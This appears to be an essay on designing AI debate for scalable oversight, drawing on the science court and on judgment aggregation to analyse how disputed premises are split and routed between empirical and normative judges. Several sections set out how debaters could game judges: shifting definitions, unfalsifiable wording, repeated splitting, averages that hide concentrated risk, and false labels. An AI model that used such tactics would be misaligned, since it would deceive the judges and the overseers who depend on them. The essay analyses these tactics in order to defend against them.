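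In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, to work out a procedure. Two case managers, one for each side, would submit lists of factual statements. At least three judges, all scientists from neighboring fields, would check that the statements contained no value preferences. Each manager would accept or challenge the other's statements, and the two would argue the challenged ones in public. The judges would then publish the agreed statements, their opinions on the challenged ones, and the questions nobody could yet answer. They would not recommend a policy.

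This design covers only the factual half of a split. The judges would have ruled on the facts, while elected officials supplied the values and decided how to combine the two. It would also still have required rulings on labels, since judges who check a statement for value preferences are deciding whether it is empirical.

The full experiment never took place. About 250 scientists, lawyers, administrators and reporters discussed the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial run. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had served on the task force, writes in *The Science Court* (1993) that the new administration had other priorities, though it was not hostile, and the plans faded.

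Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 news report that also covered the science court, describes an attempt to use one in a dispute over a 172-mile power line that two utilities wanted to run across farmland in western Minnesota. In March 1977 the governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court on health and safety, and officials at two funding bodies were willing to pay for it. The utilities accepted that scope. The farmers wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go and whether the utilities should be able to take land without the owners' consent, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich refused, and the court never met.

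Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the protesters and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The farmers objected to losing land without their consent to meet a need they doubted, and they saw the science court as a forum for side issues. Before anyone had written a factual statement, the two sides were already fighting over which part of the dispute to split off. AI debaters could do the same. For example, the challenger in the pesticide debate might reject any split whose only factual question is about liver disease.

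The Department of Energy did use an adversarial procedure of this sort in 1977, to assess eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics attacked it, and a panel separately scored the physics, the technology and the desirability of the reactor. Kantrowitz told Physics Today that the department, unlike the governor of Minnesota, had enough power to impose the procedure. The designer of an AI debate has that power too, because debaters in training have to follow the designer's rules. But the official in charge noticed that critics sometimes came to agree with the advocates when the evidence was convincing. He thought the participants had behaved more like scientists than lawyers, whereas a system trained to win has no habit of conceding to convincing evidence.

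### Mazur's power-line trial

Mazur tried one step of the science court on a power-line dispute in New York State. He wanted to know whether a referee with no power to punish anyone could get hostile experts to write factual statements that evidence could test. He published the result in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, the leading scientific critics of the lines. Two of the three authors had therefore taken part on the same side, although Mazur says he worked independently of them during the trial.

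Mazur wrote to Marino and Becker, who were critics of the lines, and to four experts who had argued that the lines were harmless. Only Marino and Becker produced a list. It had three statements, and most of the other experts called it vague and untestable.

| Statement in the first list | Objection |
|---|---|
| Fields of this very low frequency can cause biological effects in people | "Biological effects" covers too much, and nobody can prove that a field cannot have any |
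| The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects | Nobody has said how probable "likely" is |
| No effect that is likely to occur can be shown to be nonhazardous | To refute this, someone would have to prove that no hazard exists |

Mazur passed the objections on, and Marino and Becker rewrote the list. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely to differ from an unexposed group in their growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular functioning, and behaviour. They gave sample measurements for each item, such as height and weight for growth, or reaction time and short-term memory for behaviour. An opponent could now refute a claim by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

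One of the four experts still found the list almost impossible to judge. He asked for the strength of the field, a clearer period of exposure and a complete set of measurements, because otherwise Marino and Becker could answer any negative study by proposing something else to measure. Two others thought the list was specific enough for them to say that the claims were false for humans. The fourth did not comment. Mazur slightly overstated this response when he later wrote that the experts generally found the revision much improved.

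The exchange settled one point about an opposing expert's views. Marino and Becker had believed he thought biological effects from weak fields were impossible, but he told Mazur that he held no such view. Nobody had found this out because the two sides had almost no direct contact while they were opponents from 1974 to 1977.

Mazur could not get the experts to debate what was left. Those who defended the lines refused as a group to take part in anything like a science court. One called the adversary approach "anti-science", a second thought a hearing would give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve, and a third feared that an untried court might "go wrong". In 1993 Mazur wrote that he had ended the exercise himself because it was already clear that the factual issues could be isolated. Both accounts can be true if the exercise he ended was the redrafting, but the experts' refusal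 is more useful to anyone designing a debate.

Marino and Becker count the trial as largely successful, which seems fair for the factual part, the easier half of the procedure. But the word "nonhazardous" in the original list is missing from the revised one. The revised list includes the claim that exposed people will differ from others, but leaves open whether the difference would harm them. The trial produced neither a value part nor a linking definition, so if a study had found slightly slower reactions, someone would still have had to decide whether that was a hazard.

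### Mazur's lessons and the case against separation

By 1993 Mazur could also draw on a few hearings that Kantrowitz had run at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on chemical leaks at Love Canal and the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur wrote that separating facts from policy had not been a serious problem in any of these trials, and called the philosophical objection a red herring. He wanted only blatant policy preferences removed, not values that everyone in the dispute shared.

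He also found that opponents disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected, and that rewording removed some of the disagreements. If AI debaters behaved similarly, splitting a premise would often lead to concessions and take little of the judge's time. But the participants in the hearings behaved as they would in a university seminar, and nobody was rewarded for winning.

The claims that remained in dispute were always ones that nobody could settle at the time, usually for lack of data. Mazur concluded that the judges were unnecessary, because a panel would only report that the question had no answer yet, whereas a referee could help the two sides write out where they agreed and disagreed. AI debate can't drop the judge during training, because the verdict supplies the reward. If the same pattern held there, the empirical judge would often receive a factual part that no available evidence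 could settle. The ruling would then depend on which side has the burden of proof, and assigning that burden is a value judgement that the split was supposed to remove.

Mazur's last lesson was that the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be prodded. The pesticide example creates a similar incentive. An asserter who expects to win 65% of the time before the empirical judge won't volunteer for a split that cuts this to 49%, so it will keep amending the rewrite. The rule therefore needs a limit on amendments and a fallback rule for when the debaters fail to agree.

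Critics of the science court doubted that facts and values could be separated. Casper argued in 1976 that choosing which factual questions matter already involves political and value judgements, and that facts without those judgements are not what the public needs. Cranor's objection is more technical. Animal studies use higher doses than people get from drinking water. Cranor expects that opposing scientists might agree on how many tumours the animals developed but would be unlikely to agree on a chemical's potency in humans at low doses, because that estimate depends on policy choices. The factual part of the pesticide premise, "less than one extra case per million" at 5 micrograms per litre, is an estimate of this kind.

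Kantrowitz accepted that the decision to separate facts from values is itself a value judgement. He defended it because officials with the power both to state the facts and to choose the policy will be tempted to slant the facts towards the policy, especially when their audience has no first-hand knowledge. When Vice President Al Gore dismissed the science court in a 1993 report, partly because he doubted that scientific and policy issues could be separated, Kantrowitz replied that Gore didn't want to separate them. Kantrowitz's defence doesn't resolve the difficulty Cranor raised, which would remain even if everyone had good motives. It does apply to AI debate, where the judge knows less than the debaters and a debater who keeps facts and values mixed can slant one to support the other.

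Mazur's trials give some reason to think that a referee can fix bad wording, but much less reason to think that splitting a premise once will separate a carcinogen estimate from the policy choices built into it. Debaters could state those choices as further value parts, such as "when animal studies conflict, the regulator should rely on the more alarming one", but each addition gives them something else to dispute.

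### Pinning down a definition

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI ran into the problem of shifting definitions while testing debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater would make a claim X that could mean either X1, which was true but didn't support the conclusion, or X2, which supported the conclusion but was false. When the honest debater attacked X, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant X1. When the honest debater attacked the step from X to the conclusion, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant X2.

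One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater said that once the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and the water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air, and the debater switched between the two meanings as needed. The honest debater could explain the trick, but not reliably in 250 characters per argument. Splitting the premise would let the asserter do the same with "safe", using one meaning in the factual part and another in the linking definition.

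The team's remedy was to let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of its opponent and quote the answers to the judge. The copy is taken just after the opponent makes a claim, before it knows which point will be attacked. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". Asked what "between" means, the copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". That range contains only one prime, 7, so the claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the count of two would have been right, but the counts for the separate ranges would no longer have added up to the total.

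For the pesticide premise, the challenger could ask a copy of the asserter, saved before the premise is split, "Would the water still be safe if one household in fifty faced forty times the average risk?" If the copy says yes, the challenger can take that commitment to the normative judge. If it says no, an average is the wrong measure for the factual part. This is easier with AI debaters than with human ones because a designer can save a copy of a model, whereas the OpenAI team had to imitate copies of human debaters by backtracking or by splitting them into teams.

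Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no figures, and they expected that some evasive strategy might still defeat it. Their puzzles also had right answers, whereas an honest asserter may never have decided whether "safe" covers the case of one household in fifty. Two honest copies could then answer differently and look as if they were lying. A commenter on the writeup raised the same worry about questions obscure enough to make honest copies disagree.

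### Letting the models agree on the split

Mazur's idea of mediation without a ruling has a recent counterpart in AI oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has two models look for the truth together instead of defending fixed answers. In each round, they identify the crux, the premise or step where their arguments diverge, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

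They compared this with ordinary debate on 620 hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly at the start. The judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with the collaborative method and 49.2% with debate. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, so debate gave these judges nothing useful beyond the two candidate answers. But always trusting the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the collaborative method.

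The judge did very little checking. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, that judge almost never corrected them. With the same pair of models, the method beat debate by 6.3 points when the judges were weakest but lost to it by about 3 points when they were stronger.

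A designer could use a similar method to draft splits. Two models with no stake in the debate would look for the crux of "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe" and write the factual and value parts, which the debaters would then argue about. Giving the drafting to the debaters would be risky, because Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they did not train anything with the method. But two neutral models that share a view of acceptable risk might agree on a rewrite with that view built in, and the judge would probably not object. None of the questions in the experiment asked for a value judgement, so the results can't show how often this would happen.

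### How a debater could game a split

A debater who drafts the factual part can word it so that no evidence could refute it. Marino and Becker give the example of someone who claims that five gallons of apple juice a year have harmful effects. To reject the claim, a judge would need evidence against every possible illness, so the report would leave apple juice under suspicion for no reason. In a real case, an opponent of supersonic aircraft proposed that a science court consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", a claim that any reduction above zero would make true.

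In the pesticide debate, the challenger's rewrite might say that the residue "may affect the health of some people who drink it". One defence against such vague wording is to require every factual part to name a finding that would refute it. Based on the objections to Marino and Becker's revised list, the rule should probably also require the list of measurements to be complete, so that a debater who loses on height and weight can't move on to bone density.

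The challenger can also keep splitting. Each part of a rewrite may itself contain a word like "acceptable" or "extra", and each new part gives a judge another chance to reject the premise. Suppose the empirical judge would accept the original premise with probability 0.8, and the challenger splits off five more parts, each of which a judge would accept with probability 0.95. If the rulings are independent, the premise survives with probability 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.62, and the asserter's chance of winning the debate falls from 0.65 to 0.56, even though a judge would probably accept any one of the added parts. A designer could allow one split per premise, or borrow a rule from the OpenAI debates, where a debater could concede or contest objections but only one contested objection went forward to the next round. Under that rule, the challenger would have to rely on a single part, so adding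 others wouldn't help it.

A value hidden in the choice of measure is the hardest trick to detect. Suppose 2% of the population drinks from wells beside the sprayed fields and faces a risk of 40 extra cases per million, while everyone else faces 0.2. The average is just under one per million, so the factual part is true and the empirical judge should accept it. The asserter chose an average because it hides the higher risk to people who drink from the wells. The challenger would have preferred the risk to the most exposed household, which is also factual. Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in their physics debates, where the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true.

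The remedy is to repeat the measure in the value part, so that it reads "an average of one extra case per million is acceptable, however unevenly the cases fall". Rewording the factual part would not help, because nothing is wrong with it as a statement of fact. With the measure in the value part, the normative judge has to rule on the average as well as the number, and the challenger can raise the wells with the judge who can take them into account. This works only if the challenger notices the problem before drafting ends.

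### What a split costs in judge time

The debaters do most of the drafting, but somebody has to check that the parts add up to the original premise. Call the judge time spent on this d. If h_E is 1 when the debaters contest the factual part and 0 when they don't, and h_N does the same for the value part, then

judge effort = d + h_E × c_E + h_N × c_N.

With the earlier figures of 30 minutes for the empirical judge and 45 for the normative judge, and an invented 10 minutes for d, a fully contested split takes 85 minutes. It takes 40 minutes if the debaters contest only the estimate, and 55 if they contest only the acceptable level of risk. A separate hearing on the linking definition could add as much as 45 minutes in any of these cases, although a hearing on a narrow question may well be shorter than one on the whole premise.

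With these numbers, splitting the premise takes less time than sending it whole to one judge only if the debaters concede both parts, or if they concede the value part of a premise that would otherwise have gone to the normative judge. Mazur's experts conceded a good deal once they saw each other's claims in writing. A debater trained only to win would contest any part it had even a small chance of winning, unless the designer penalized losing a hearing.

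## Sending the disputed premise to both judges

Splitting a premise only works if the debaters can agree on how to rewrite it. A designer can avoid the rewriting by sending the disputed premise to both judges exactly as the asserter worded it. After a classification challenge, nobody decides whether the premise is empirical or normative. Instead, the empirical judge and the normative judge each hear the debaters on the whole premise, and each accepts or rejects it.

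The designer then needs a way to handle disagreement between the judges. Suppose the asserter in the pesticide debate has dropped the word "safe" and claims only that no study has found a rise in disease at 5 micrograms per litre, which is an empirical premise. Suppose also that the empirical judge accepts it with probability 0.8, and the normative judge, who knows less toxicology, with probability 0.7. If their rulings are independent, the judges disagree 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7).

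A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two judges, because the vote will be tied. List and Pettit (2002) point out in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that ties cause trouble for any group with an even number of members, and that a group that acts only when everyone agrees will usually get nothing done. In the pesticide debate, waiting for agreement would mean answering "nobody knows yet" on more than a third of challenged premises like this one, which would help whichever debater gains from delay. So the designer has to choose in advance how to combine the two answers, and that choice largely determines which labels a debater will challenge.

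### If both judges must accept

Under the stricter rule, the premise stands only if both judges accept it, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. As before, the asserter wins the debate with probability 0.75 if the premise stands and 0.25 if it falls. The asserter therefore wins with probability 0.53, compared with 0.65 if the empirical judge had ruled alone. The challenger raises its own chance of winning by 0.12 by objecting to a correct label.

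That is more than twice the routing gain, which is 0.05 here. A challenge now adds a second judge who can reject the premise, instead of moving the premise from one judge to the other. If the asserter had labelled the premise "normative", a challenge would still be worth 0.07. A debater trained to win should therefore learn to challenge every label, right or wrong, on any premise that matters.

This doesn't depend much on the assumption of independence. The chance that both judges accept can't exceed the smaller of their separate chances. Even if the empirical judge accepted everything the normative judge did, the premise would stand with probability 0.7, and challenging the label "empirical" would still be worth 0.05.

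Requiring both judges to accept a premise suits mixed premises such as "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe", because the whole premise is false if either its empirical or its normative part fails. But when a premise is purely empirical, the rule lets the normative judge veto a factual claim.

### If one acceptance is enough

Under the looser rule, the premise is rejected only if both judges reject it. It is accepted with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, and the asserter wins with probability 0.72. A challenge now lowers the challenger's chance of winning, by 0.07 if the label was "empirical" and by 0.12 if it was "normative". Correlation between the judges can't reverse this either, because the chance that at least one judge accepts the premise is always at least as high as each judge's own chance of accepting it.

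A rational opponent would never challenge a label, because doing so would only give the asserter a second chance. The rule therefore adds no judge time, but it also leaves false labels unchecked. The asserter could label "one extra case per million is acceptable in exchange for the larger harvest" as empirical if it expected the empirical judge to be more sympathetic, and the opponent would stay silent despite seeing that the label was false. The rule also gets mixed premises wrong. If the toxicology is sound but the risk is intolerable, the premise stands whenever the empirical judge rules correctly.

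*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares the same two arrangements in organisations. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy, any one of several decision makers can approve it. Suppose two evaluators make independent errors, and each approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. A hierarchy then approves 81% of the good projects and 9% of the bad ones, while a polyarchy approves 99% and 51%. Sah and Stiglitz found the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible. Their finding probably doesn't carry over to debate, where a system trained to win would look for bad premises that one of the judges is likely to accept.

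The figures of 0.56 and 0.94 assume that the judges' errors are independent, which may be unrealistic if trained models do most of the judging. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same model several times and took a majority vote. On one benchmark, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for juries of Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. The majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on 82 of 83 items that a judging system called Jev confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

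The judges in these experiments all answered the same question. An empirical judge and a normative judge would have different instructions and training, so their rulings should be less correlated than those judges' rulings were. With a correlation of 0.5, the premise in the example would stand with probability 0.65 if both judges must accept it and 0.85 if one is enough.

### If a judge may decline

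Under both rules, the normative judge must rule on a premise that may contain nothing normative. The designer could instead let each judge answer "there is nothing here for me to decide". Each judge would then either rule or decline, and the four possible combinations would determine the premise's label.

| Empirical judge | Normative judge | Likely reason | What the protocol should do |
|---|---|---|---|
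| Rules | Declines | The premise is empirical | Apply the empirical judge's ruling |
| Declines | Rules | The premise is normative | Apply the normative judge's ruling |
| Rules | Rules | The premise is mixed, or one judge has overreached | Require both to accept, and make each state the question it answered |
| Declines | Declines | The premise is a definition, or each judge thinks it belongs to the other | Apply a default fixed in advance |

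When both judges rule, their written questions show whether they answered different ones. If one answered "how many people will fall ill?" and the other "is that too many?", the premise should stand only if both accept it. If both answered the first question, the normative judge has overreached and the protocol should ignore its ruling. But someone has to identify the overreach, which amounts to ruling on whether the premise is empirical or normative. Two courts can likewise both claim a case or both decline it, and some countries have a special tribunal for these conflicts of jurisdiction.

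When neither judge rules on the premise, one of the debaters can exploit whatever default applies. If the default is to reject the premise, the challenger will try to persuade each judge that the other should rule on it. If the default is to accept it, the asserter will write premises that neither judge thinks it should rule on. Sending the premise to the judge named on the asserter's label seems safer, but it rewards a false label whenever both judges decline.

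Suppose each judge is right about its own competence 80% of the time, and the judges' mistakes are independent. For the premise about studies, the empirical judge rules alone 64% of the time, the normative judge rules alone 4% of the time, both rule 16% of the time, and neither rules 16% of the time. A groundless challenge is worth about 0.09 to the challenger if the premise is rejected when neither judge claims it, but only 0.02 if it goes to the judge named on its label instead. The challenge was worth 0.12 when both judges had to accept.

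Misrouting looks rare here, at 4% compared with 20% for a meta-judge of the same accuracy, but the 4% figure depends on the judges making mistakes independently, which is again doubtful. The debaters would make the same arguments about the label to both judges. An argument that convinces the empirical judge to decline, on the grounds that the premise is really about values, would probably also convince the normative judge to rule. If the judges always made their mistakes together, the normative judge would decide 20% of these premises alone, and allowing judges to decline would work no better than appointing a meta-judge.

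### The discursive dilemma

Even when both judges stay within their fields, their answers may combine into a result that neither believes. Philosophers and economists study this problem as judgment aggregation. The standard example is the discursive dilemma, the voting puzzle that Irving mentioned in his podcast interview. List and Pettit describe an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

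| | Is the danger serious? | Is the guard effective? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's votes are inconsistent even though each employee's are consistent. A majority accepts each of the three conditions, which together imply giving up the pay rise, but everyone votes against giving it up. The employees buy the guard if they follow their votes on the conditions and keep the money if they follow their votes on the conclusion.

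List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight and treat every proposition the same way. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments that includes everything those judgments imply.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to two judges who answer different questions. The employees' trouble comes from majorities made up of different people, but a single empirical judge decides alone. Giving one judge authority over the facts and the other over the values also abandons equal weight. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List recommends a similar arrangement as one way out, in which specialists vote only on the premises in their field and the group derives its conclusion from those votes. The dilemma could still arise if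 several people served as the empirical judge and voted on connected claims.

A related result in Dietrich and List's *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (2004) applies more closely. They imagine a committee on global warming. Half of its members are experts on whether emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause warming. Each half says yes to its own question and no to the other's, so every member denies that warming will happen. Yet if the committee trusts each half on its own question, it must conclude that warming will happen. Dietrich and List prove that when the propositions are connected, no procedure can give two people the final say on one proposition each, adopt every unanimous judgment and always produce consistent conclusions.

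In the pesticide debate, suppose the empirical judge thinks the residue causes less than one extra case per million but finds even that unacceptable. The normative judge would accept one case per million but suspects the number is higher. Both think the premise "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe" is false. If each answers only the question in their own field, both say yes and the premise is accepted. If each judges the whole premise, both say no and it is rejected. Sending the whole premise to both judges can therefore avoid the paradox, but it also has the empirical judge ruling on acceptable risk and the normative judge ruling on toxicology.

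It seems better for the judges to stay within their fields, even if they sometimes reach a result that neither believes. In the example, each judge rejects the premise only because of an opinion on the other's subject, so their agreement is weak evidence that the premise is false. This argument is weaker if the normative judge has spotted a real flaw in the toxicology, and a designer might want to let that judge report the flaw to the empirical judge.

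A debater could also exploit how the judges divide the question. List describes three experts voting on whether air pollution exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre, whether that much pollution would raise the risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents face a raised risk. From the same votes, the group concludes that residents are at risk if it starts from the first two claims, but that they are not if it starts from another pair. In a debate, the asserter might try to convince the empirical judge that its question is only about the average risk, leaving the normative judge to assume that somebody else has considered the people who drink from the wells. The textbook *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says it is not at all clear how to combine judgments of different types.

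### Two audiences and unwelcome facts

In separate hearings, the asserter could use a different meaning of "safe" with each judge, as UK AISI's warning about shifting definitions suggests. Giving both judges the same transcript makes this harder. But if both judges must accept the premise, a shared transcript also helps the challenger, who needs to persuade only one judge and can address its whole argument to the more receptive one, while the asserter has to explain the toxicology to one judge and justify the risk to the other within the same length limit.

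*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they rule. Such checklists have made different judges' decisions more consistent in competitive debating, although consistent judges can still be wrong. A checklist might also stop a normative judge from reacting to one vivid line about children drinking the water.

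A normative judge might also reject a well-supported fact because it supports an unwelcome conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how strongly existing beliefs affect verdicts. In its debates on ten scientific and technological topics, roughly half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, so many still chose the wrong answer.

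The results for model judges varied more. When instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may partly have been playing a role, and the beliefs were about facts, so applying these results to a judge with strong moral views requires an inference. Still, it would be unwise to assume that debate will change a normative judge's convictions.

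Asking the normative judge a narrower question might help. The judge could be told to assume that every factual claim in the premise is true, and to reject the premise only if something else in it is unacceptable. The premise that no study has found a rise in disease is purely factual, so a judge who followed the instruction would accept it, and a debater would gain nothing by challenging it without grounds. But the judge would still have to decide which claims in a premise are factual, and debaters could argue about that.

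Letting the judges confer can make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues found that when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave way, including those who were right. Discussion barely changed the accuracy of human groups, while simply counting human judges' votes raised it from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after. Discussion did help seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five different models. All these judges were answering the same question, but the results still suggest recording both rulings before the judges confer.

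Carro and colleagues got their best human results, 65.3%, by giving more weight to confident judges. The same weighting would break ties between the empirical judge and the normative judge, but it makes little sense when they answer different questions. The normative judge may be sure that one extra case per million is tolerable, but that confidence shouldn't count toward deciding the number of cases.

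### What the second hearing costs

Sending the premise to both judges takes c_E + c_N, or 75 minutes with the earlier figures. That is 45 minutes more than a single hearing for a premise labelled "empirical" and 30 more for one labelled "normative". If both must accept, having the judges sit in turn reduces the expected total to 66 minutes, because the second isn't needed once the first rejects. But requiring both to accept also encourages a challenge to every label, so most premises would take the extra time. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the cost of each further evaluation against the errors it prevents.

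The alternative is to pay a meta-judge for a ruling on the label and accept that some rulings will be wrong. Let c_2 be the time for the second hearing, and let H be the harm from one misrouted premise, measured as the judge time a designer would spend to prevent it. Hearing the premise twice is better when

c_2 < c_M + (1 − a) × H,

provided that the combination rule removes the harm. With a second hearing of 45 minutes, a label ruling of 10 minutes and a meta-judge who is right 80% of the time, H has to exceed 175 minutes. If the meta-judge is right only 65% of the time, 100 minutes is enough.

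The first two combination rules fail the proviso when a premise is purely empirical. The right outcome is whatever the empirical judge would decide alone. If the premise about studies is challenged groundlessly and the judges rule independently, each method departs from that outcome with the following probability.

| How the protocol handles the challenge | Chance of departing from the empirical judge's ruling | Expected judge time |
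|---|---|---|
| Both judges must accept | 0.24 | 75 minutes |
| One acceptance is enough | 0.14 | 75 minutes |
| Judges may decline | 0.05 | 48 minutes |
| A meta-judge rules on the label | 0.08 | 43 minutes |

In the third row, each judge takes 10 minutes to decline, and if both decline, the premise goes to the judge named on its label. Letting judges decline has a small advantage over using a meta-judge, which disappears if the two judges make the same mistakes about their competence. The meta-judge does better when the challenge is justified. If the asserter had falsely labelled this premise "normative", the chance of a wrong outcome would be 0.11 when judges may decline but would stay at 0.08 with a meta-judge.

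A second hearing is easier to justify for mixed premises. "Residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe" depends on both the toxicology and how much risk is acceptable. If the meta-judge sends it to only one judge, that judge will be unsuited to assess one of those questions, however accurate the meta-judge is. If the debaters contest both questions, requiring both judges to accept the premise means that a suitable judge rules on each, and the 75 minutes are spent on two rulings that the debate needs anyway.

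## Having a third judge rule on the label

When a premise belongs wholly to one judge and the only doubt is which, holding two full hearings takes longer than necessary. A meta-judge can instead rule on the label alone, which takes 10 minutes in the pesticide debate, and then only one judge hears the premise. The instruction "rule on the label" is too vague to follow by itself, so the designer has to decide what the meta-judge sees, what question it answers, who wins if it is unsure, when it rules and whether its rulings bind later disputes.

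### Instructions for the meta-judge

If the meta-judge sees only the premise, the debaters can't mislead it with arguments, but the premise may not show what they disagree about. For example, nobody can tell from the sentence "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe" whether the debaters disagree about liver disease or about how much risk is tolerable. Each debater could therefore add one sentence stating which part of the premise is in dispute.

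A challenger could abuse this by claiming to dispute only the acceptable level of risk and then attacking the toxicology in front of the normative judge. To prevent that, the challenger's statement should be binding, so that disputing only the acceptable level concedes the toxicology. The probability that the normative judge accepts the premise would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6, the same as for the value part of a split premise. The asserter's chance of winning before that judge rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and the routing gain falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If the challenger disputes both parts, neither label fits, and the meta-judge needs a third option, which is to have the premise split or send it to both judges.

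If a false label carries no penalty, the meta-judge has no reason to presume that the asserter's label is correct. The asserter will always choose the label that sends the premise to the judge it prefers, so the label reveals only that preference. The challenger always prefers the other judge and will contest any label that matters as long as it has some chance of success. Letting a label stand unless the challenger persuades the meta-judge that it is wrong would make sense if most labels were honest.

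Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a presumption in favour of the label raises the chance that a correct label survives a challenge from 0.8 to 0.9, but lowers the chance that the meta-judge overturns a false one from 0.8 to 0.65. With the original routing gain of 0.20, the challenger's expected gain from a groundless challenge falls from 0.04 to 0.02, while the asserter's expected gain from a false label rises from 0.04 to 0.07. If half of all labels are false, the meta-judge's overall accuracy falls from 80% to 77.5%. The presumption becomes more attractive if a penalty leads debaters to label most premises honestly.

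An early ruling prevents a wasted hearing before the wrong judge, but most premises in a recursive debate never reach a judge, so many early rulings are unnecessary. Suppose each ruling takes 10 minutes and the debaters label twelve premises on the way to the one that a judge finally hears. Ruling on every label as it comes up takes 120 minutes, while waiting and ruling only on the premise that is heard takes 10. But if the meta-judge waits, the debaters have to choose which premise to attack without knowing who will judge it.

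Within a debate, a ruling should also cover paraphrases of the same premise. Otherwise the loser will reword the premise and try again.

### How courts handle mixed questions

Courts have argued for two centuries about who should decide mixed questions of law and fact. A question of law is about what a legal rule requires, and a question of fact is about what happened. This distinction doesn't match the one between normative and empirical premises. The length of a filing deadline is a question of law that involves hardly any value judgement. Whether a driver took reasonable care depends heavily on value judgements, yet American courts generally leave it to the jury, whose job is to find facts. A meta-judge therefore can't use court decisions to determine which premises are normative. They are useful as examples of what happens when two decision-makers share a set of questions and someone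 has to say which of them has final authority.

In law, the label matters most on appeal. An appeal court decides questions of law afresh but overturns a finding of fact only for clear error, which means it must be firmly convinced that the lower court made a mistake. A mixed question is usually about how a legal rule applies to established facts. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026), Jon Newman, a federal appeal judge, describes four ways in which American appeal courts have reviewed rulings on mixed questions. Each has a rough counterpart in AI debate.

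| Approach to a mixed question | What the appeal court does | Rough counterpart in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as law | Decides it afresh | Send every mixed premise to the normative judge |
| Treat it as fact | Overturns the ruling only for clear error | Send every mixed premise to the empirical judge |
| Take it apart | Reviews the legal part afresh and the factual part for clear error | Split the premise |
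| Ask which part predominates | Treats the whole question as the kind that predominates | Have a meta-judge send the whole premise to the judge suited to its main part |

The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018) is the leading case for asking which part predominates. Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, owed more than $10 million to a bank and $2.76 million to its own parent company. To reorganise over the bank's opposition, Lakeridge needed the consent of a creditor who was not an insider. A member of the parent company's board sold the parent's claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, who then consented. The bank argued that Rabkin was an insider because he and the board member were romantically involved.

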